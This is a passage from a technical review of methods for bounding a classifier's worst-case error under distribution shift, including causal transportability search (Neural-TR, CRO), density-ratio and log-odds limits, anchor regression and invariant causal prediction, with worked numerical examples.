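1. Write the target risk as a sum over the label and the features that the classifier uses. Drop every variable that is neither one of these nor a cause of one, and split the others into confounded groups, as in the procedure for an exact risk.
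2. If some source shares all the mechanisms of a group with the target, fit a probabilistic model of that group to the source's data and keep it fixed from then on. Any type of model will do.
3. For each remaining group, set up networks for the target and for every source, and give two domains the same weights wherever they share a mechanism.
4. Adjust these weights by gradient ascent to make the target risk plus Λ times the log-likelihood of the source data as large as possible.
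5. Return the target risk at the end of the search, along with the target model that produced it.

The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the source networks assign to the source data. It is highest when the networks reproduce the data's distribution, so Λ controls how closely the networks must fit the data during the search.

Jalaldoust and colleagues illustrate how the search can be reduced with an example that has nine binary features, a binary label and a classifier that predicts 1 if X1 or X4 is 1. X3 drops out because it is not a cause of X1, X4 or the label. The other variables form three groups. Source 1 supplies the group of X4, X5 and the label, and source 2 supplies the group of X6 to X9. The search then covers only the third group, X1 and X2, instead of all ten variables.

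If Λ is small, the search can raise the risk by fitting the source data badly. Suppose the target risk is a probability q that a source shares with the target, and the estimate of q from the source data is 20%. (Neural-TR would fix such a probability in step 2, but it makes the arithmetic easy.) If Λ, the weight on the average log-likelihood per source case, is 1, the sum in step 4 is highest at q = 45%. With Λ = 10 the result is 21.7%, and with Λ = 100 it is 20.2%. A low Λ at least errs on the safe side, because it makes the maximum too high. A very high Λ can slow the search down, because the fit to the source data dominates every step.

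A worst-case figure is also hard to judge without a simple rule to compare it with. In one simulation, Jalaldoust and colleagues predict lung cancer from demographic factors, smoking and tar in the lungs, in a target domain where the mechanism that determines smoking may differ. They report a worst-case error close to 0.4 for three predictors, and give the measure as mean squared error. Predicting a 50% probability of cancer for everyone has a mean squared error of 0.25 in every target. If the reported figures are mean squared errors, all three predictors have a higher worst-case error than this constant guess.

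### Coloured digits

The image experiment uses coloured MNIST, a standard test made from images of handwritten digits. The label is 1 if the digit is five or more and 0 otherwise, and each digit is red or green. The colour matches the label (red for 1, green for 0) in 90% of cases in source 1 and 80% in source 2. In the selection diagram, the greyscale digit determines the label, the label influences the colour, and the digit and colour make the image. Only the mechanism that sets the colour may differ in the target.

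Both sources therefore share P(y) and P(image | colour, label) with the target. Jalaldoust and colleagues train a conditional generative adversarial network to represent P(image | colour, label), so that it generates an image for a given label and colour. The only unknown is P*(colour | label), which consists of two numbers, the share of green among images with label 0 and the share among images with label 1. The search for the worst target therefore takes place in two dimensions, even though each image has 2,352 values.

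They used Neural-TR to evaluate classifiers from three common training methods:

- Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) pools the source data and minimises the average error.
- Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the error in whichever source has the highest error.
- Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for a representation of the image on which one and the same classifier is the best in every source.

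The table compares them with a coin toss, a classifier trained on greyscale images, and Causal Robust Optimization (CRO), a training method built on Neural-TR:

| Classifier | Worst-case error |
|---|---|
| ERM | about 95% |
| Group DRO | about 90% |
| IRM | about 65% |
| Coin toss | 50% |
| Greyscale classifier | 25% |
| CRO | about 25% |

The results for ERM and group DRO are expected, given how the data are generated. In the standard version of this test, a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, so even a classifier that reads every digit correctly has an error of 25%. A classifier that uses only the colour has an error of 10% in source 1 and 20% in source 2. The best rule in both sources is to follow the colour whenever it disagrees with the digit, so this rule has the lowest average error and the lowest error in the harder source. Group DRO protects against targets that are mixtures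 of the sources, in which the colour would agree with the label between 80% and 90% of the time. It does not protect against a target in which the colours are swapped, where a rule based only on colour is always wrong.

No classifier can guarantee an error below 25% here, because colours might be random in the target domain, which would leave the digit as the only useful evidence.

Jalaldoust and colleagues caution that the comparison is not direct. CRO uses the selection diagram, and the three baseline methods cannot. The greyscale result shows how much the diagram's information helps. A developer who knows that only the colour mechanism may change can convert the images to greyscale, train in the ordinary way and reach the same 25%. CRO would be more useful for a feature that is harder to remove from the input.

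### The same bound without a generator

If the source data record each image's colour, a developer can find the worst case without a generator or a search. Let e(y, c) be the classifier's error on images with label y and colour c. Only the colour mechanism may change, so these error rates are the same in every domain, and the target risk is

R*(h) = Σ_y P(y) Σ_c P*(c | y) e(y, c).

For each label, the inner sum is an average of the errors on red and green images with unknown weights. It is highest when every image with that label has the colour on which the classifier does worse. The worst-case risk is therefore

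Σ_y P(y) max_c e(y, c),

the sum over labels of P(y) times the larger of the two error rates.

Suppose a classifier errs on 5% of images whose colour agrees with the label and on 90% of the others:

| Domain | Colour agrees with label | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | 90% | 13.5% |
| Source 2 | 80% | 22% |
| Worst target | 0% | 90% |

With 1,000 images from each source, about 300 have a colour that disagrees with the label, so the estimate of 90% has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points. This estimate comes from real images, whereas one from a generator also depends on how closely the generated images resemble real ones, because a classifier may do better or worse on generated images.

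The formula also works for other recorded variables with a few possible values. Suppose 30% of a hospital group's patients are ill, and that this share is the same in the target, but the rule for sending patients to one of three scanners may change. A classifier has these error rates:

| | Scanner A | Scanner B | Scanner C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 10% | 15% | 30% |
| Healthy patients | 5% | 8% | 4% |

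In the worst target domain, scanner C scans all ill patients and scanner B scans all healthy ones. The error there is 0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 8%, or 14.6%. This assumes that the target has no fourth type of scanner.

The formula fails if some combination never occurs in the source data. If all source images with label 1 were red, there would be no green ones on which to measure the error. A generator could still produce pictures for that combination, but only by extrapolating from the other three combinations. When the changing variable isn't recorded or has very many values, like the lighting in a photograph, a developer may have to model how the images arise.

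The formula also suggests a simpler way to train, which is to use group DRO with the four combinations of colour and label as its groups. Group DRO did badly because its groups were the two sources. With the four groups, the lowest error it can achieve in the worst group is 25%, which a classifier reaches by ignoring colour. Like the diagram, this choice of groups relies on knowing that the link between colour and label may change.

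### Causal Robust Optimization

Neural-TR returns a bad target for a classifier as well as its risk there, and CRO uses these targets as training data. It works as follows:

1. Start with any classifier, such as a random one.
2. Run Neural-TR to find the target with the highest risk for the current classifier.
3. If that risk is no more than a tolerance δ above the classifier's highest risk on the targets collected so far, stop and return the classifier.
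4. Otherwise, draw data from the new target and add them to the collection.
5. Train a new classifier to minimise its highest risk across the collected targets, and go back to step 2.

Step 5 is group DRO, but with generated targets in place of the sources. In the coloured-digit experiment CRO needed three rounds, and with exact steps they would go like this:

| Round | Current classifier | Highest risk on targets collected so far | Worst-case risk | New target |
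|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Guesses at random | none collected | 50% | Green always goes with label 1 |
| 2 | Predicts 1 for green | 0% | 100% | Red always goes with label 1 |
| 3 | Reads the digit | 25% | 25% | none, so CRO stops |

In round 1 every target is equally bad for a random classifier, so the search ended by chance at one with green for label 1. After round 2, the collection contains two targets with opposite colours. A rule that gains from colour in one loses at least as much in the other, so the best classifier ignores colour. Jalaldoust and colleagues show the same three rounds in their slides, and their paper reports worst-case risks close to these.

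Their Theorem 3 states that CRO always stops when features and labels are discrete, and that with large enough source samples it returns a classifier whose worst-case risk is within the tolerance δ of the lowest possible. The proof of the second part uses the fact that each collected target is a possible target, so the best classifier's highest risk on the collection cannot exceed its worst-case risk. The highest risk of CRO's classifier on the collection is no greater than the best classifier's. When CRO stops, the worst-case risk of its classifier is at most δ above that classifier's highest risk on the collection.

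This reasoning holds only if step 2 finds the true worst target and step 5 finds the true best classifier. For neural networks, neither is certain, even with unlimited data.

The theorem also compares only deterministic classifiers. In the vaccination example with the confounder, the best of these has a worst-case risk of 95.75%, while predicting by coin toss has a worst-case risk of 50%.

Theorem 3 doesn't limit the number of rounds. If every step is exact, CRO stops when a classifier comes up a second time, because that classifier's worst target is already in the collection. With a single binary feature there are four classifiers, so CRO must stop by the fifth round. With ten binary features there are 2^1,024 classifiers, too many for this limit to be useful in practice. Jalaldoust and colleagues say in their slides that the approach depends on large computational resources.

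### Searched and exact worst cases

In the small examples, the neural search fell short of the exact worst cases:

| Classifier | Example | Neural search | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 (causes and W) | Ten causes | about 90% | 100% |
| h3 (Z only) | Ten causes | about 5% | 10% |
| h(x) = not x | Vaccination with confounder | about 18% | 95.75% |

For h1, the shortfall matters little in practice, because nobody would use a classifier whose error could be 90%. For h3, Jalaldoust and colleagues give the correct limit of 10% in their slides. In the vaccination example, a health authority that relied on the 18% would believe the classifier is right for at least four people in five, when it could be wrong for nearly everyone.

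The figure for h3 may come from a plateau, where the risk hardly changes in any direction. The search can get from 5% to 10% only by making the parity of the ten causes predictable. Suppose each cause starts with a probability of 40% in the target. The parity is then so close to evenly split that the risk of h3 is within a millionth of a percentage point of 5%, whatever the mechanism of W. Moving one cause to 30% changes the risk by less than another millionth of a point. Jalaldoust and colleagues evaluated their models with 1,000 samples at a time, which gives an estimated risk of 5% a standard error of 0.7 points, so a change this small would be undetectable. The risk of h1 has no such plateau, because the causes cancel out of its error.

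In the vaccination example, the search may have stalled near the model without a confounder, which has a target risk of 18.6%. In an NCM, a confounder has an effect only if both vaccination and infection depend on the common random number u. Starting from a model where neither does, making just one depend on u leaves the risk unchanged, and making both depend on it slightly barely changes the risk. For example, if u shifts the chance of vaccination in the target up or down by one percentage point, and shifts the chance of infection for vaccinated people by one point in the same direction, the risk rises by 0.01 points. The slope of the risk is therefore zero at the model without a confounder, although much worse targets exist further away. That model also fits source 1 perfectly, so the likelihood term doesn't push the search away from it.

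Both explanations are guesses, because Jalaldoust and colleagues don't report where their searches started. The second explanation also doesn't account for why their sampling method, which doesn't follow a gradient, gave a matching figure.

Averaging the runs could lower the figures further. They repeated each search ten times from different starting weights and plotted the mean. For a worst case, the highest run is the relevant one, provided that its networks fit the source data. If nine runs found a target with a risk of 95% and one stalled at 45%, the mean would be 90%, even though a risk of 95% is possible.

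More runs and more varied starting points make gradient ascent less likely to miss the maximum, but it still can. Its result therefore tends to underestimate the worst-case risk and is not a guaranteed upper bound.

This problem also affects CRO through its stopping rule. When Neural-TR misses the worst target, the new risk looks no higher than those already in the collection, so CRO stops too early and reports a worst case that is too low. In the two simulated examples, CRO returned h3 with a reported worst case of 5% and h(x) = not x with 18%. Choosing h3 was still right, because no deterministic classifier in that example has a worst case below 10%. In the vaccination example, CRO's choice ties with predicting infection for everyone.

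### Exact bounds for the unknown part

A developer can use neural networks for the parts of a large problem that a source supplies and an exact method for the rest. Tan and colleagues note that linear or polynomial programming can give tight bounds when all the observed variables are discrete. These programs can be too large to solve, but the first two steps of Neural-TR often make them smaller.

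With the coloured digits, the rest is two numbers, and a one-line formula gives the maximum. In the vaccination example, the small linear program that gave 95.75% computes it. The search then adds no error to the bound, but the bound still has sampling error and depends on the accuracy of the fixed models.

If the unknown part is too large to solve exactly, a looser bound may still be easy to prove. For example, the 10% limit for h3 follows from a single fact about the mechanism of Z, so proving it doesn't require a search over the ten causes.

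For real images, defining the causal diagram may be a bigger obstacle than computing the worst case. Jalaldoust and colleagues acknowledge that their approach applies to a narrow class of problems because someone has to define this diagram, and that images and text are difficult to reason about in causal terms. The diagram was known in the coloured-digit experiment because the colours were artificial. With scans from a new hospital, a developer would have to say in advance which aspects of the image could change, and would need either a record of those aspects in the source data or a generator that can vary them one at a time.

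## How does a limit on the size of the shift tighten the bound?

A selection diagram sets no limit on how much a mechanism may change, so the worst case is often a target domain that nobody expects. For the classifier h1 in the running example, the worst case is a target in which W is always the opposite of the hidden variable U_YW, although the two differ in at most 2% of cases in either source. If a developer has reason to think the mechanism of W will change only a little, the worst-case risk is much lower.

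A limit can also change which classifier is safest. h1 is wrong exactly when W differs from U_YW, so if that happens in at most 5% of target cases, its worst-case risk is 5%. The worst-case risk of h3 stays at 10%, because the causes may still change in any way. The developer should therefore prefer h1 whenever the limit on W is below 10%.

### Two worked cases

Suppose a classifier is wrong about 2% of healthy people and 20% of ill people, and that 5% of people in the source are ill. Its source risk is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 20% = 2.9%. Under label shift with no limit on its size, the target risk could approach 20%. If the developer knows that at most 30% of people in the target are ill, the target risk is at most 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 20% = 7.4%.

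The total-variation bound gives 27.9% for the same shift, which is looser than the label-shift bound with no limit on the size of the shift. The total-variation distance between the domains is 25 percentage points because 25% of the population changes from healthy to ill. The bound adds all 25 points to the source risk, as if the classifier were always right about the healthy people and always wrong about the ill people who replace them. The classifier's error rate is 2% on healthy people and 20% on ill people, so the shift adds only 4.5 points to the risk.

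The limited worst case is harder to estimate than the source risk. With 2,000 source patients, only about 100 are ill, so the 20% has a standard error of four percentage points. The standard error is therefore 1.2 points for the worst case and 0.4 points for the source risk.

A similar calculation works for covariate shift. Suppose a classifier's error rate is 2% on a group that makes up 90% of source patients and 30% on the remaining 10%. Its source risk is 4.8%, and its worst-case risk without a limit on the shift is 30%. If neither group may more than double its share, the difficult group can make up at most 20% of target patients, and the worst-case risk is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 30% = 7.6%.

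| Largest allowed growth of a group's share | Difficult group in the target | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 4.8% |
| 1.5 times | 15% | 6.2% |
| 2 times | 20% | 7.6% |
| 5 times | 50% | 16% |
| 10 times or more | 100% | 30% |

### The worst share of cases

With more than two kinds of case, let w(x) = P*(x)/P1(x) be the factor by which cases with features x become more or less common in the target. This factor is called the density ratio. Under covariate shift,

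R*(h) = Σ_x P1(x) w(x) e1(x),

where e1(x) is the source error on cases with features x. The factors must average 1 over the source. If none may exceed 1/α, the risk is highest when the cases with the largest errors get the factor 1/α, until they make up a share α of the source, and all other cases get 0. The worst-case risk is therefore the mean of e1(x) over the worst α share of source cases.

When the limit is 2, α is one half. The worst half of the source patients is the difficult 10% and another 40% from the easy group, and their mean error is (0.1 × 30% + 0.4 × 2%)/0.5 = 7.6%, as before.

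The formula uses the error rate for each kind of case, not the individual mistakes. Putting all the misclassified patients into the worst half would give 4.8%/0.5 = 9.6%. This is the correct worst case if the relation between features and label may also change, provided no combination of features and label more than doubles its share. In general, the risk under such a limit is at most R1(h)/α for any classifier and any kind of shift.

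A limit on the density ratio also assumes that the target contains no new kinds of case, because a case with probability zero in the source must also have probability zero in the target, however large the limit is.

### When only one decision changes

Hospitals with similar patients may still differ in a single practice, such as which patients get a blood test. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, extend the formula to this kind of shift. The user divides the variables into three groups:

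- Z, whose distribution stays the same, such as age and disease status
- W, whose distribution given Z may change, such as whether a doctor orders the test
- all other variables, whose distribution given Z and W stays the same

The user also chooses the share α (1 − α in the paper's notation). The method then takes the worst α share of cases separately for each value of Z, so the mix of ages and diseases does not change. If Z is empty and W contains all the features, this is the formula for covariate shift.

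The computation requires estimates of both the expected loss for each combination of W and Z and the cut-off for the worst share at each value of Z. Subbaswamy and colleagues fit both with machine learning on one part of the source data and apply them to another part. They then use the actual losses to correct the result, which makes it less sensitive to errors in the fitted functions and allows a confidence interval. The standard error grows in proportion to 1/α, so a small worst share requires a lot of data. Subbaswamy and colleagues warn that the fitted functions may also smooth over rare cases with high loss, which makes the estimated worst-case loss too low.

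They tested the method on a classifier for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hospitals A and B had similar patient populations, but A ordered a particular laboratory test for 11% of emergency patients and B for 23%. Using 10,000 patients from hospital A, they estimated the classifier's worst-case accuracy for different shares. At a share of 39%, the worst-case sample had the same testing rate as hospital B, and the estimated accuracy roughly matched the classifier's real accuracy there.

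This is a single comparison between two hospitals in the same network, and it used hospital B's testing rate to choose the share. But a developer could often do the same, because a testing rate is much easier to get than verified diagnoses. Accuracy is also a weak measure here because only 2.1% of the patients had sepsis, so a classifier that never reported sepsis would be correct for 97.9% of them, whatever the testing policy.

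### Limits in log-odds

A limit on the density ratio may still allow implausible targets. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) gives an example in which doctors test 27% of healthy patients and 73% of ill ones. If α is 20%, the worst case is a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no ill ones. Even a limit of 2 on the ratio allows a hospital that tests 54% of healthy patients and only 46% of ill ones, and it is hard to imagine why a hospital would do that.

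Their alternative is to change the mechanism by a parameter δ with a clear meaning. For a yes-or-no variable such as a test order, δ is added to the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no". Raising the log-odds by 1 multiplies these odds by about 2.7. If δ is the same for everyone, a hospital can test more or fewer patients, but it will always test ill patients more often than healthy ones:

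| Change in testing | Healthy patients tested | Ill patients tested |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 73% |
| Extreme case with a density ratio of at most 2 | 54% | 46% |
| Log-odds up by 1 for everyone | 50% | 88% |
| Log-odds down by 1 for everyone | 12% | 50% |

The developer can also use separate parameters for healthy and ill patients, or for several mechanisms at once, and limit the length of the vector δ to λ. The set of all targets within this limit is a parametric robustness set.

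For one δ, reweighting the source data gives an estimate of the risk, but searching over all δ this way is slow and the estimates can vary a lot between samples. Thams and colleagues therefore use a second-order approximation around the source:

risk at δ ≈ source risk + δ·g + ½ δ·Hδ.

The vector g and the matrix H describe how the risk starts to change as δ moves away from zero. Both can be computed from source data, because they depend on how the loss varies with the shifting variable among cases with the same causes. For example, if the classifier is wrong more often about tested patients than about similar untested ones, more testing will raise the risk. Standard software can quickly find the maximum of the quadratic expression in δ that g and H define, for δ of length at most λ, even though the expression may have several peaks.

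Thams and colleagues tried this on a classifier that predicts gender from images of faces. They generated artificial faces so that they could change how often attributes such as baldness or lipstick occurred, and they let 31 parameters vary, with λ = 2. The shifts they found lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4% on average, and the approximation had predicted 86.3%. In one of these shifts, the share of older women who are bald rose from 4.7% to 10.9%. None of 400 random shifts of the same size lowered accuracy as much as this. With λ = 8, the average drop was 23 percentage points.

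The approximation was slightly pessimistic in this experiment, but it isn't a guaranteed bound, and it becomes less reliable as λ grows. The method also requires the developer to record the variables whose mechanisms may change. It can handle a change in how often people wear glasses, but not a change in how glasses look in an image.

In small problems, the limit can go into an exact formula. The coloured-digit classifier has an error of 5% when colour and label agree and 90% otherwise, so its worst-case risk without a limit was 90%. In source 2, colour and label agree in 80% of cases. If the log-odds of agreement can fall by at most 1 from that rate for each label, the target's agreement rate is at least 59.5%, and the worst-case risk is 39.4%. This limit is slightly larger than the difference between the two sources, which is 0.8 in log-odds.

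### Anchor regression

*Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method for linear models that is also based on comparing a new shift with the differences between sources. The label here is a number, such as a patient's blood pressure, and the loss is the squared error. An anchor A is a variable that nothing else in the model influences, such as an indicator of the hospital that supplied each case.

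Let r = Y − b·X be the error of a linear predictor with coefficients b, and let r̄_A be its average within each source domain. All variables have mean zero over the sources. The main theorem states that

E[(r − r̄_A)²] + γ E[r̄_A²] = the highest expected squared loss over all shifts of strength up to γ.

The left side uses only source data. It splits the ordinary squared loss into a part within domains and a part between them, and multiplies the part between domains by γ. At strength γ, the squared size of the shift may be up to γ times that of the shifts among the sources. With γ = 5, shifts may be up to √5, or about 2.24, times as large. The equation holds for any b, so a developer can use it to find the worst-case loss of an existing predictor. Anchor regression chooses the b that minimises that loss.

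At γ = 1, the left side is the ordinary source loss, so least squares already gives the best protection against shifts of the size seen in the sources. As γ grows, the solution approaches the instrumental variables estimate, which uses only differences between domains and recovers the causal effect under further assumptions.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues illustrate this with two equally common domains, A = 1 and A = −1, and a hidden confounder H:

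- X ← A + H + U_X
- Y ← X + 2H + U_Y

H, U_X and U_Y are independent and normal with variance 1. In the target, a fixed number t replaces A. The expected squared loss there is

(1 − b)²t² + (3 − b)² + (1 − b)² + 1.

This gives the following losses:

| Method | γ | b | Source loss | Worst loss for t up to 2.24 in size | Loss at t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1 | 1.67 | 3.67 | 5.44 | 14.3 |
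| Anchor regression | 5 | 1.29 | 4.10 | 4.43 | 6.1 |
| Instrumental variables | no limit | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The causal coefficient is 1, and a predictor that uses it has the same loss however far X shifts. But this loss is higher than anchor regression's until the absolute value of t reaches about 3.5. A developer who expects moderate shifts would therefore accept a higher loss for protection that isn't needed. In another example from the same paper, the hidden confounder shifts instead of X, and the causal coefficient does worse than least squares and anchor regression at every size of shift tested.

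The theorem assumes that all relations are linear and that a shift adds something to the variables without changing the coefficients or the noise. It gives a worst-case squared error, not an error rate, so it doesn't directly answer the question for a classifier. It covers only shifts in the directions in which the source domains differ.

### Shifts in new directions

Suppose the source hospitals differ in their patients' blood pressure but have the same age distribution, and the target hospital has older patients. The source data then show what happens to the label when blood pressure shifts, but not when age does. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (Kostin, Gnecco and Yang, 2025) studies such shifts in a linear model with confounders.

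If age shifts by s, the label changes by β·s, where β is the true effect of age, and the prediction changes by b·s. This adds s²(β − b)² to the expected squared loss. Source data can't determine β, because age and the label may be correlated through a confounder. Without an assumption about the size of β the worst case is therefore infinite, even when s is small. If β is between −C and C, the largest added loss is

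s²(C + |b|)².

The general formula of Kostin, Gnecco and Yang has the same form. It adds the loss in an unshifted reference domain, a term for shifts in directions seen in the source domains, and a penalty like this one for shifts in new directions. The developer has to set limits on both the new shift and the true coefficients.

For example, let C = 2, and suppose that using age with b = 1 instead of ignoring it lowers the source loss by 3. In the worst case, a shift of s then adds 9s² to the loss of the predictor that uses age and 4s² to the loss of the one that ignores it. With s = 0.5, the shift adds 1.25 more to the loss of the predictor that uses age, which is less than the reduction of 3 in source loss. With s = 2, it adds 20 more. The two worst-case losses are equal when s is about 0.77.

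Ignoring age doesn't remove the risk, because the label still changes with age by an unknown amount. If the shift is in known directions, a predictor can use the known coefficients to make the added loss zero. No predictor can do this for new directions, and the lowest achievable worst-case loss keeps growing with s². For large shifts, the best predictor ignores the new directions.

The researchers also compared how well predictors estimated the activity of one gene from that of three others. They trained the predictors on ordinary cells and cells with one of the three genes switched off, then tested them on mixtures that included cells with a different one of the three switched off. When the test data contained only the kind of shift seen in training, anchor regression was among the best methods. When some of the shifts were new, it did worse than least squares, and the predictor designed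 for new directions did better than both. These results compare test errors, so they support using the method to train predictors but do not show how accurate its worst-case figures are.

### Who sets the limit?

Every method here takes the limit as an input. We can measure how much the sources differ from one another using source data, but to set a limit for the target we need a reason to think the target won't differ much more. For the classifier whose error rates differ between healthy and ill people, the 30% limit could come from a disease registry that covers clinics like the target. A limit on a testing rate might come from national guidelines or from asking the new hospital.

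Past shifts can help set the limit if the next one is likely to resemble them. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), which is about decisions based on forecasts, sets the limit at a high quantile of the forecast errors. A bank could similarly record how far each year's applicants differed from the previous year's. But even if the yearly changes are like random draws, the bank would need 99 of them to set a limit with only a 1% chance of being exceeded, by the same 1/(k + 1) rule that applies to randomly drawn domains. The 5% limit on W in the running example would be hard to justify with data from only two sources.

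Experts can also state how likely each feature is to stay the same. *Mixed-feature Logistic Regression Robust to Distribution Shifts* (2025) converts these probabilities into weights that penalise changes to stable features more heavily in the search for the worst case. For a feature with two categories, the weight is the logarithm of ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the stated probability. The weight is 0 at 50%, 2.2 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%, so the result depends on whether an expert can tell 90% from 99%. For numerical features, the method assumes that shifts have no trend in either direction, which would be wrong for incomes when wages are rising.

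With unlabelled target data, we can measure only the shift in the features, but *Beyond Reweighting* (2024) finds some evidence that the size of this shift also indicates how far the relation between the features and the label has shifted. In data from two large replication projects, its measure of the shift in the features was generally an upper bound on its measure of the shift in the outcome given those features. This pattern might justify a limit in similar studies, but it doesn't always hold. With the faulty scanner that produced grey patches at random, only the relation between the features and the label shifted.

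Recent theoretical work on calibration mostly assumes some knowledge of the target. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) considers a developer who knows the distance between source and target but not the direction of the shift. The limit is set to that distance, so the target is among the distributions considered. But for a classifier, measuring this distance would require labelled target data. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) derives a limit from calibration data. This limit shrinks towards zero as the data grow, which makes sense only if the data come from the population of interest.

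Setting the limit slightly wrong usually does little damage. If the assumed limit is 30% but 40% of people in the target are ill, the classifier in the first worked case has an error of 9.2% instead of 7.4%. A mistake about which mechanisms can change may be worse. If a new strain of the disease raises the error on ill people from 20% to 40%, the target error is 13.4% at a prevalence of 30%, even though the limit on prevalence was correct. Thams and colleagues warn that a worst case may create false confidence if the specified shifts omit important real changes.

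When nobody can defend a particular limit, a developer can instead calculate how large a shift the clinic could tolerate. If the clinic accepts an error of up to 10%, the classifier in the first worked case is good enough as long as no more than 44% of people are ill. In the case with two groups of patients, the difficult group could grow to 2.86 times its source share. A doctor who can't predict the prevalence may still be confident that it will stay below 44%.

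## Can the causal assumptions be learned from the source domains?

The causal results so far need a diagram showing which mechanisms may change. A developer with scans from five hospitals may not have such a diagram, but can check whether any features have the same relation to the label in all five data sets. If some do, one might expect that relation to hold in a sixth hospital.

### Testing every set of features

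Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this idea into a procedure for finding the direct causes of a label. It is called invariant causal prediction:

1. For every set of features, including the empty set, test whether the label has the same distribution given those features in all source domains.
2. Keep the sets that pass.
3. Return the features that belong to every one of these sets.

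One version of the test fits a single linear regression to the pooled data and checks whether its errors have the same mean and variance in each source.

The running example has 12 features and therefore 4,096 feature sets. If we knew the source distributions exactly, only the set of all ten causes would pass. If one cause is left out, Y agrees with the parity of the other nine in 74% of cases in source 1 and 50% in source 2. If W is added, the relation also differs between the sources, because when W = 1, Y disagrees with parity(C) in 96% of cases in source 1 and 92% in source 2. The procedure returns the ten causes without using the diagram or any information about which mechanisms differ.

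The procedure's guarantee applies to any set S* of features that has the same relation to the label in all sources. If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time, then with probability at least 95%, every feature the procedure returns belongs to S*. This is because a returned feature belongs to every set that passed its test, including S* if S* passed. The guarantee can fail only if the test rejects S*, so there is no need to correct for the other 4,095 tests.

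If the label's mechanism is the same in all sources and no confounder connects the label with its causes, the label's distribution given its direct causes is the same in every source. In simulations with 100 settings, Peters and colleagues found that their procedure kept the rate of false selections at or below 5%, while the rates of all the other methods reached 40% or more.

However, the procedure may miss causes. With only one source, the empty set always passes, so the procedure returns nothing. The same can happen with two sources if they differ too little for the sample size. In the running example, 46.8% of cases have Y = 1 in source 1 and 50% in source 2. With 1,000 cases from each, a test at the 5% level fails to detect this difference about 70% of the time, and the procedure then returns nothing.

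More varied sources make it easier to learn the direct causes. In linear models with normal noise, Peters and colleagues prove that all the direct causes can be identified from enough data if, for each feature, some source changes only that feature. Two sources are also enough if the second changes the noise of every feature by a random amount.

If the label's mechanism differs between sources, often no set of features passes the test and the procedure identifies no causes. If there is a hidden confounder, the procedure may return a feature that is not a direct cause of the label, although under some further assumptions that feature will still be an indirect cause and not an effect.

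### From stable relations to the diagram

For prediction, we need to know which relations will hold in the target, whether or not they are causal. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim prove that stable relations in the source data can answer this without a known diagram, under two assumptions:

- Stability of mechanisms: all domains have the same causal diagram, and a mechanism that is the same in all sources is also the same in the target.
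- r-faithfulness: if the label has the same distribution given a representation in two sources, this is because the diagram blocks every path from S to the label, and not because several changes happen to cancel out.

Under these assumptions, the source data determine the distribution of Y given a representation R in the target domain if and only if that distribution is the same in all source domains.

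The "only if" part holds because stability of mechanisms always allows a target identical to one of the sources. If P(y | r) differs between two sources, the target could match either. For the "if" part, suppose a path from the target's S node to the label is open. It starts at a variable whose mechanism may change in the target, and by stability this mechanism must also have changed between two sources. The same path would then be open between those two sources, which r-faithfulness rules out when P(y | r) is the same in both.

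This result assumes less knowledge than a selection diagram does, so its conclusions are weaker. In the vaccination example without a confounder, knowing which mechanism each source shared with the target fixed the target risk at 18.6%. From the data alone, we see only that both mechanisms differ between the sources. Both may also differ in the target, so the risk could be anything.

When a stable relation does exist, it can limit the target risk directly. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim consider classifiers for which two error rates are the same in every source: the share of positive predictions that are wrong and the share of negative predictions that are wrong. Under their assumptions, both rates carry over to the target. Suppose 10% of the patients whom a classifier flags are healthy, and 4% of the others are ill. Its target risk is then

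R*(h) = 10% × P*(h(X) = 1) + 4% × P*(h(X) = 0),

so it must be between 4% and 10%. Unlabelled target data would supply the share of flagged patients and hence the exact figure.

### The step that no source data can test

The stability of mechanisms is an assumption about the target, so source data cannot confirm it. In *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015) explain that one can test whether a set of features has a stable relation to the label across the sources, but not whether that relation also holds in the target.

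For example, suppose two source hospitals have different proportions of older patients but use the same test kit for a disease. In both hospitals, 10% of younger patients and 40% of older patients are ill. The kit gives a positive result for 90% of ill people and 5% of healthy people. The label (ill or healthy) therefore has the same distribution in both hospitals given age alone, and also given age and the test result.

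Invariant causal prediction would return only age, which belongs to both passing sets. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues point out that this caution leads to poor predictions. In this example, the best rule using age alone is to call everyone healthy. Their method chooses the passing set with the lowest error on held-out source data, which here is age with the test result. The best rule using both features is to follow the test.

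Now suppose that half the target's patients are older and that its laboratory may use a new kit, which detects only 60% of ill people and flags 30% of healthy people:

| Rule | Source 1 (20% older) | Source 2 (70% older) | Target with the same kit | Target with the new kit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the test | 5.8% | 6.55% | 6.25% | 32.5% |
| Call everyone healthy | 16% | 31% | 25% | 25% |

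Data from the two source hospitals could not show the developer how the classifier performs with the new kit, and neither could data from a hundred hospitals with the old kit.

The relation between age and illness could also change, for example if a new strain made the disease more common among younger patients.

*Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) makes the same assumption in another form, namely that every mechanism that can change already differs between at least two sources. In the test kit example, the developer would have to ask the laboratory whether this is true.

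### When is an invariant predictor the safest choice?

Suppose we know that the label's distribution given some set of features is the same in every possible target domain. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove that predicting the label's mean given those features then minimises the worst-case squared error, provided that everything else can change in any way. Their method assumes linear relations, but they also prove a nonlinear version.

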